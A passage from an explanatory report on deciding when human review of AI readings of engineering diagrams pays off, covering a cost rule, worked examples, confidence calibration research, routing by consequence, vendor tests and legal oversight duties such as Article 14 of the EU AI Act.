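- p is the chance that the reading contains a consequential misreading, meaning one that would lead someone to a worse decision.
- d is the catch rate.
- L is the extra cost if someone finds the error later or never finds it.
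- c is the cost of the review, including any delay.

Without a review, misreadings cost pL on average. With one, the team pays c for the review plus an average of p(1 − d)L for the errors the reviewer misses. Review is cheaper when c + p(1 − d)L is less than pL, which simplifies to the condition above.

Similar rules have a long history in machine learning. *Edges Before Embeddings* (2026) traces them to Chow's rule, which describes the best policy for a classifier that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. If reviewers caught every error, a team would review a reading whenever p was greater than c / L. Because reviewers miss some errors, the threshold rises to c / (dL).

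The rule allows for at most one consequential misreading per reading. Where several are likely, p can stand for the expected number instead. The rule also leaves out correct entries that a reviewer changes by mistake, so the true benefit of review is a little smaller.

### Two worked cases

Both cases use invented numbers. In each, p is 10%, d is 60% and c is $150, which covers about an hour of an engineer's time and a small cost for the delay.

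In the first case, the web service from earlier handles customer payments, and the reading will be used in its threat model. Uncorrected misreadings cost an average of $20,000 each. Most lead to a modest redesign after launch, and a few lead to a breach. The expected saving from review is 0.10 × 0.60 × $20,000 = $1,200, or eight times the cost of the review.

In the second case, a firm is converting 10,000 old plant drawings into a searchable archive. If a misreading keeps a sheet out of the search results, someone spends about $30 worth of time finding it. Reviewing every drawing would cost $1.5 million and save an average of $1.80 per drawing, or about $18,000 in total.

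The next table shows what happens as models improve and p falls.

| p | Saving per threat model | Worth $150? | Saving per archived drawing | Worth $150? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2,400 | Yes | $3.60 | No |
| 10% | $1,200 | Yes | $1.80 | No |
| 5% | $600 | Yes | $0.90 | No |
| 1% | $120 | No | $0.18 | No |
| 0.1% | $12 | No | $0.02 | No |

For the threat model, review costs more than it saves when p is below 1.25%. If reviewers become less attentive as errors become rarer, and d drops to 30%, that threshold rises to 2.5%. For the archive, review would cost more than it saves even if every reading had a consequential misreading, because it would save only $18 per drawing.

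When the loss from a misreading, L, is large, review can be worthwhile even after models become much more accurate. If misreading a relief valve could cause $2 million of damage on average, a $150 review that catches 60% of such errors is worth its cost until the probability of a misreading, p, falls below one in 8,000.

L depends on how people use the reading, and that can change. An engineer might take a reading from the archive five years later and use it in a hazard analysis. The archive should therefore mark its readings as unreviewed, so that the engineer knows to check the one they need.

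### Estimating the chance of a misreading

Published scores give only a rough idea of p. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models 377 questions about large mechanical, architectural and transport drawings. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 52.65%. But a wrong answer to a hard question isn't the same as a misreading that changes a threat model. The benchmark also did not test GPT-6 Astra.

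A team can estimate p by thoroughly checking a random sample of its own readings. If n readings contain no consequential misreadings, p is probably below about 3 / n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 30 clean readings, p could still be as high as about 10%. Showing that p is below the 1.25% threshold in the first case would take about 240 clean readings. The checkers will miss some errors too, so two people should check this sample independently.

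A team often needs only a rough range for p. If it believes p is between 5% and 30%, it should review the payment service's reading but not the archive's.

### Four review policies

A team with many readings can review all of them, a random sample, those that software flags, or none. Suppose there are 1,000 readings, with p, d and c as before, so 100 of them contain a consequential misreading. The software flags 200 readings, including 50 of those 100. The table shows the cost of the reviews plus the cost of the remaining misreadings.

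| Policy | Reviews | Misreadings left | Total cost if L = $30 | If L = $2,000 | If L = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 40 | $151,200 | $230,000 | $950,000 |
| Review a random 10% | 100 | 94 | $17,820 | $203,000 | $1,895,000 |
| Review what software flags | 200 | 70 | $32,100 | $170,000 | $1,430,000 |
| Review nothing | 0 | 100 | $3,000 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |

Reviewing nothing is cheapest when L is $30, reviewing only the flagged readings is cheapest at $2,000, and reviewing everything is cheapest at $20,000. This follows from the cost rule, because p is 50 / 200, or 25%, among the flagged readings and 50 / 800, or 6.25%, among the others. At $2,000, a review saves $300 on average for a flagged reading but only $75 for an unflagged one. At $20,000, reviewing even an unflagged reading saves more on average than it costs.

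Flagging helps only if p is higher among the flagged readings than among the rest. Software that flagged 200 readings at random would do no better than a random sample of the same size.

Reviewing a random sample is never the cheapest policy in this table, but it is the only policy short of full review that measures how common errors are across the whole set. It can show that p has risen after a change of model, or that a batch from one contractor is unusually bad. A team can also set a limit in advance, such as two consequential misreadings in 50 sheets, and review the whole batch if the sample exceeds it.

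### Routing by confidence

The software needs some basis for its flags. One option is to ask the model how confident it is in each item and send the doubtful ones to a person. If s(X) is the confidence score for a reading X, and the software accepts readings with a score of at least t, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) defines two measures:

Coverage(t) = P(s(X) ≥ t)

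Risk(t) = E[loss | s(X) ≥ t]

Coverage is the share of readings that the software accepts without review, and risk is the average loss among them. In the example with 1,000 readings, coverage is 80%, and risk is 6.25% if each consequential misreading counts as a loss of one. A low risk is of little use if the software accepts only a handful of readings. The paper recommends choosing the threshold on one set of documents and testing it once on another. It also recommends reporting the critical errors left among accepted readings, the reviewers' workload and the total delay.

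Recent studies give reasons not to rely on a multimodal model's own confidence. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) found that models often gave 95% confidence or more to wrong answers. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was above 20 percentage points for every model with every prompting strategy.

Training can narrow that gap without making a model's confidence follow its reasoning more closely. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence often barely changed when the image, its reasoning or its answer was replaced with something quite different. One model trained to give better confidence scores had an average gap of only about 8 points, but it did worse after that training on two measures of how well its confidence followed its reasoning. A model could hesitate and correct itself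 several times, then report high confidence in a wrong answer.

*VL-Calibration* (2026) examined the causes of confident errors using 1,000 hand-checked examples. The main cause was that the model misperceived visual details or described details that weren't in the image. In other cases, the model's expectations overrode the image. The researchers counted any confidence above 0.40 as high, which is a low threshold, but both causes match the errors that models make on diagrams.

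Suppose the model wrongly connects the administrator's laptop to the gateway with 97% confidence, and the software accepts any reading above 90% without review. Raising the threshold to 98% would send this error to a reviewer, but if the model gives 95% confidence to nearly everything, the reviewer would then have to check nearly everything. No threshold can catch a connection the model omits, because an omitted connection has no confidence score.

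A team can test a model's confidence before using it to decide which readings a person should check. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) argues that confidence is useful for this purpose only if it falls when the evidence gets worse. The team can blur part of a drawing or erase half of a line, then ask the model to read it again. If the confidence stays the same, using it to choose which readings to check would give the team a false sense of security.

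### Better scores from outside the model

Software can build a more reliable score from other evidence. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, tested this on invoices and advertising order forms. The system combines 34 measurements, covering how legible the text is, whether a value is where such values usually appear, and whether it passes checks such as net + tax = gross. It also checks whether a second model gives the same answer.

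The researchers measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance would be 0.5 if the scores were random. It was 0.54 to 0.74 for the models' own signals and at least 0.90 for the combined score. The researchers then set thresholds to keep errors among accepted fields to at most 10%. The software could accept only 0.1% to 7.0% of fields using the models' stated confidence, compared with 49% to 72% using the combined score and the second model.

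Asking the same model five times didn't help, because it repeated many of its errors every time. The two models were small and ran with reasoning turned off, so larger ones may judge their own answers better.

A similar score would probably work less well for diagrams. The position and layout measurements contributed about half of the combined score's predictive power, and they work because a supplier's invoices usually have the total in the same place, whereas a pump can be anywhere on a plant drawing. The study also scored only the values that the models returned, so its error rates don't include omissions. An error target of 10% is loose for engineering. With a 5% target, the share of fields that the software could accept fell to 28% on the real invoices.

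The method also needs documents with known correct answers. Jin and colleagues suggest using past approved documents and routine spot checks. For diagrams, a team could use its approved readings. This is another reason to review a random sample even when most readings skip review.

### Routing by consequence

In routing by consequence, the team sorts drawings by how people will use them and requires a review wherever a misreading could be expensive or dangerous. This approach doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it still works when the model gives a wrong reading with high confidence.

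The team has to sort the sheets by risk using the drawing, its title or an equipment list. If software sorts them using the model's reading, and the reading omits a sheet's only safety device, such as a relief valve, that sheet will go in the low-risk pile.

Novo Construction, a Californian builder with about 400 staff, appears to vary human review by task. According to Bricks & Bytes' *EARLY RELEASE EPISODES*, it processes insurance certificates almost entirely by machine, with no human review. When it uses AI to compare packages of drawings, it follows the approach named in the title of Thibault's (2026) interview, *'Trust but verify'*. A certificate has a few standard fields, while a missed change on a drawing can lead a crew to build the wrong thing.

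A team can also use both consequence and confidence to decide which readings to review. It might review every reading that feeds control code, only the flagged readings for routine threat models, and a small random sample of the archive.

### The Brunel framework

*AI-assisted auditing review of mechanical engineering drawings* (Chen and Cheng, 2026), a paper in Brunel University London's repository, proposes a more detailed version of this idea. It concerns software that checks whether drawings meet engineering standards, and its design has three layers.

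1. The *perception* layer extracts items from the drawing, and records each one's location and uncertainty.
2. The *cognition* layer compares those items with approved versions of the standards. Ordinary software applies the rules, and a language model may only help with tasks such as finding the relevant clause.
3. The *collaboration* layer gathers the findings and sends critical, uncertain or conflicting ones to an authorised engineer.

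Each unresolved finding gets a label that shows what it lacks. For example, an unclear symbol goes to someone who can check whether the system recognized it correctly, while a missing parts list prompts a request for more context. If required evidence never arrives, the system makes no decision. A majority vote among AI agents can't override an unresolved conflict that affects safety. Validated low-risk tasks may need only a sample check, but high-risk or low-confidence tasks need an engineer's approval.

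In one worked example, a drawing of a connecting rod gives a hole width of 55.070 to 55.090 and a pin width of 54.992 to 55.000. Subtraction gives a gap of 0.070 to 0.098, which matches the gap stated on the drawing. When Chen and Cheng changed the stated maximum gap to 0.099, the numbers no longer agreed, so under their rules the finding would go to an engineer. In another example, a parts list runs 63, 62, 60, 59. The software is allowed to report that sequence but not to report a missing part, because someone could have deleted row 61 on purpose.

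Chen and Cheng acknowledge that they have not built a complete system. They chose the five examples by hand and transcribed the drawings themselves, so the examples don't test how the design handles a model's misreadings. They also say that further tests are needed of the thresholds for sending a finding to an engineer, the reviewers' workload, and the risk that frequent alerts will tire reviewers.

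They recommend starting in "shadow mode", in which the software runs alongside the existing process and nobody acts on its output. A team could use shadow mode to measure p for diagram readings before it stopped reviewing any of them.

### The case for full automation

The number of diagrams is the most obvious reason to automate. *Rule-based autocorrection of Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs) on graphs* reports that engineering projects often involve hundreds to thousands of P&ID sheets. An engineer who reviews six sheets a day needs 167 working days, or about eight months, to review 1,000. If a project can't wait that long, c has to include the cost of the delay, which may be much higher than the engineer's pay.

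Mapping the information on P&ID sheets by hand is also slow. *Advanced Integration of Discrete Line Segments in Digitized P&ID* (Prusty, Agarwal and Ivenger, 2025) puts the time at around three to six months, often with several rounds of review.

A fair comparison must also include people's errors. Provision (2026), which sells software that lists the work shown in construction drawings, reports that its product matched 97% of the items in lists prepared by people. A professional estimator with a fixed time budget reached 91.3% and took about four days per project. These figures come from a press release and the company's own data. In the same release, Provision reports that Claude, a general-purpose model, invented drawing marks, model numbers or other entries in 18 of the 96 items it extracted from a hospital's drawings.

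The team might also do more good by spending its review money on better readings. Li and colleagues gave four models extra overlapping close-ups of each drawing, and average accuracy rose from 36.4% to 49.3% without any human help. Letting the models search for relevant areas and reread them gave 49.7%. A third method, which had the models pick out likely areas and reread only those, helped less overall and worsened results on mechanical drawings.

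Some readings contain so many errors that correcting them takes as long as writing new ones by hand. Reviewing them has little point, and the team should either use them only where errors matter little or have a person start from the drawing. If a bad scan caused the errors, a better scan may solve the problem. *Edges Before Embeddings* similarly suggests asking for another photograph when a receipt is unreadable.

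Automation with fixed rules also treats every sheet alike, because software doesn't get tired as reviewers do, but repeated runs of a language model can differ a great deal.

### Improving models and the Signal test

Models are improving quickly, which is the strongest reason to expect more automation. CNews' *ИИ смог выявить 93% контрольных дефектов в проектной документации* reports a September 2026 test by Signal, a Russian company that sells construction management software. Signal gave several models the same 40 pages of design documents with 14 known defects, such as wrong dimensions and mismatches between drawings and specifications.

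GPT-6 Astra found 13 of the 14 defects. An engineer confirmed 21 of its 23 remarks, rejected one and considered one debatable. One of the best runs of GPT-5.6 Sol found eight defects and raised no false alarms. Qwen3-VL 8B, a small model that can run on a company's own computers, made 47 remarks, only one of which was right.

This was a vendor's own small test, and it measured how well models find defects in documents, not how well they read diagrams. Finding 13 of 14 defects is compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 99%. The results also varied between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made between 5 and 12 remarks per run in four runs on the same pages. Signal plans to use the software for a first check and have an engineer make the final decision.

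*Threat Modeling with LLMs*, a blog post about a summer research project at Carnegie Mellon University, argues more broadly that better models will remove the need for human checks. Its author built a tool that interviews a developer about a system and has the developer verify the model's output. On one sample application, the tool found 86% of the threats in a reference list, while StrideGPT, an automated tool, found 43%. The author still decided not to publish the research, partly because newer AI agents can answer many of the same questions by reading a system's source code.

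That argument is convincing for software whose code is available, but a paper drawing of a gas plant has no source code. The post also estimates, without formal evidence, that Gemini 2.5 Pro could describe architecture diagrams well enough in 99% of cases. If that meant a p of 1%, the review in the payment example would no longer be worthwhile. But the newer GPT-5.6 misread many connections in Guo and colleagues' tests, so the estimate is probably too high for many diagrams.

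### Time saved and lost

Practitioners' accounts mostly describe large time savings, though few include careful measurements. A Provision customer says in the company's press release that the software saved a senior estimator three or four days on one project. In his interview with Thibault, Colin Stoner, an executive at Novo, also describes saving time when comparing drawings.

Part of such a saving may come from someone else doing the review. Buildcheck, which makes the tool that Novo uses to compare drawings, says in Construction Executive's *A New Vision for AI* that construction experts verify every AI output before a customer sees it. A customer who counts only their own hours would leave out that work.

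*Threat Modeling with LLMs* reports that human checks reduced the model's mistakes but took a lot of time, though it did not measure how much. Alexander Popov, Signal's technical director, warns that if a model reports dozens of false errors, an engineer will spend more time checking them than the software saves. The same can happen with diagrams when software flags every faint line.

Automation can also reduce what people learn from their work, a loss that timesheets don't show. In Autodesk's *Digital Builder Ep 137*, a practitioner named Steve says that estimators learn about a job by measuring and counting from its drawings, and that they may lose this understanding if software does this work for them. He also asks how firms will train future managers once they automate the work that people learn from. An engineer who compares a reading with a drawing learns something about the plant,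 but the cost rule doesn't include this benefit.

### Where a person has to take responsibility

Some laws and professional duties require a responsible person regardless of the cost rule. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and ignore or override its output.

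High-risk systems include AI safety components of certain regulated products and those used to run the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A threat-modelling tool for an ordinary web service probably falls outside these groups. A tool that reads plant drawings to help write control code is harder to classify, because it depends on the tool's intended purpose and whether it counts as a safety component.

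These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes energy and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Even then, Article 14 will require that oversight be possible and suited to the risk, but not that a person compare every reading with its drawing. Its requirement that two people confirm a result before anyone acts on it applies only to certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data.

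Other rules assign particular work to people. The US regulation on process safety, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires a team with expertise in engineering and process operations to carry out each hazard analysis. At least one member must be an employee with experience of the process being analyzed. A company covered by this rule can use a model to prepare material for the team but can't replace the team with an automated system.

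Engineers' sign-off duties vary by country and, in the United States, by state. California's Business and Professions Code requires a licensed civil engineer to prepare civil engineering plans or be in responsible charge of them, and to sign and seal the final versions. The code's definition of responsible charge requires independent control and judgement, so an engineer who only seals a model's output would not meet it.

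The Construction Index, a British trade publication, warns that blaming the computer will be no defence in court and that a person must be able to support each decision with evidence and reasoning. An engineer who signs control logic can still use the cost rule to decide how closely to check the readings behind it, but L should then include the engineer's liability and the risk to their licence as well as damage to the plant.
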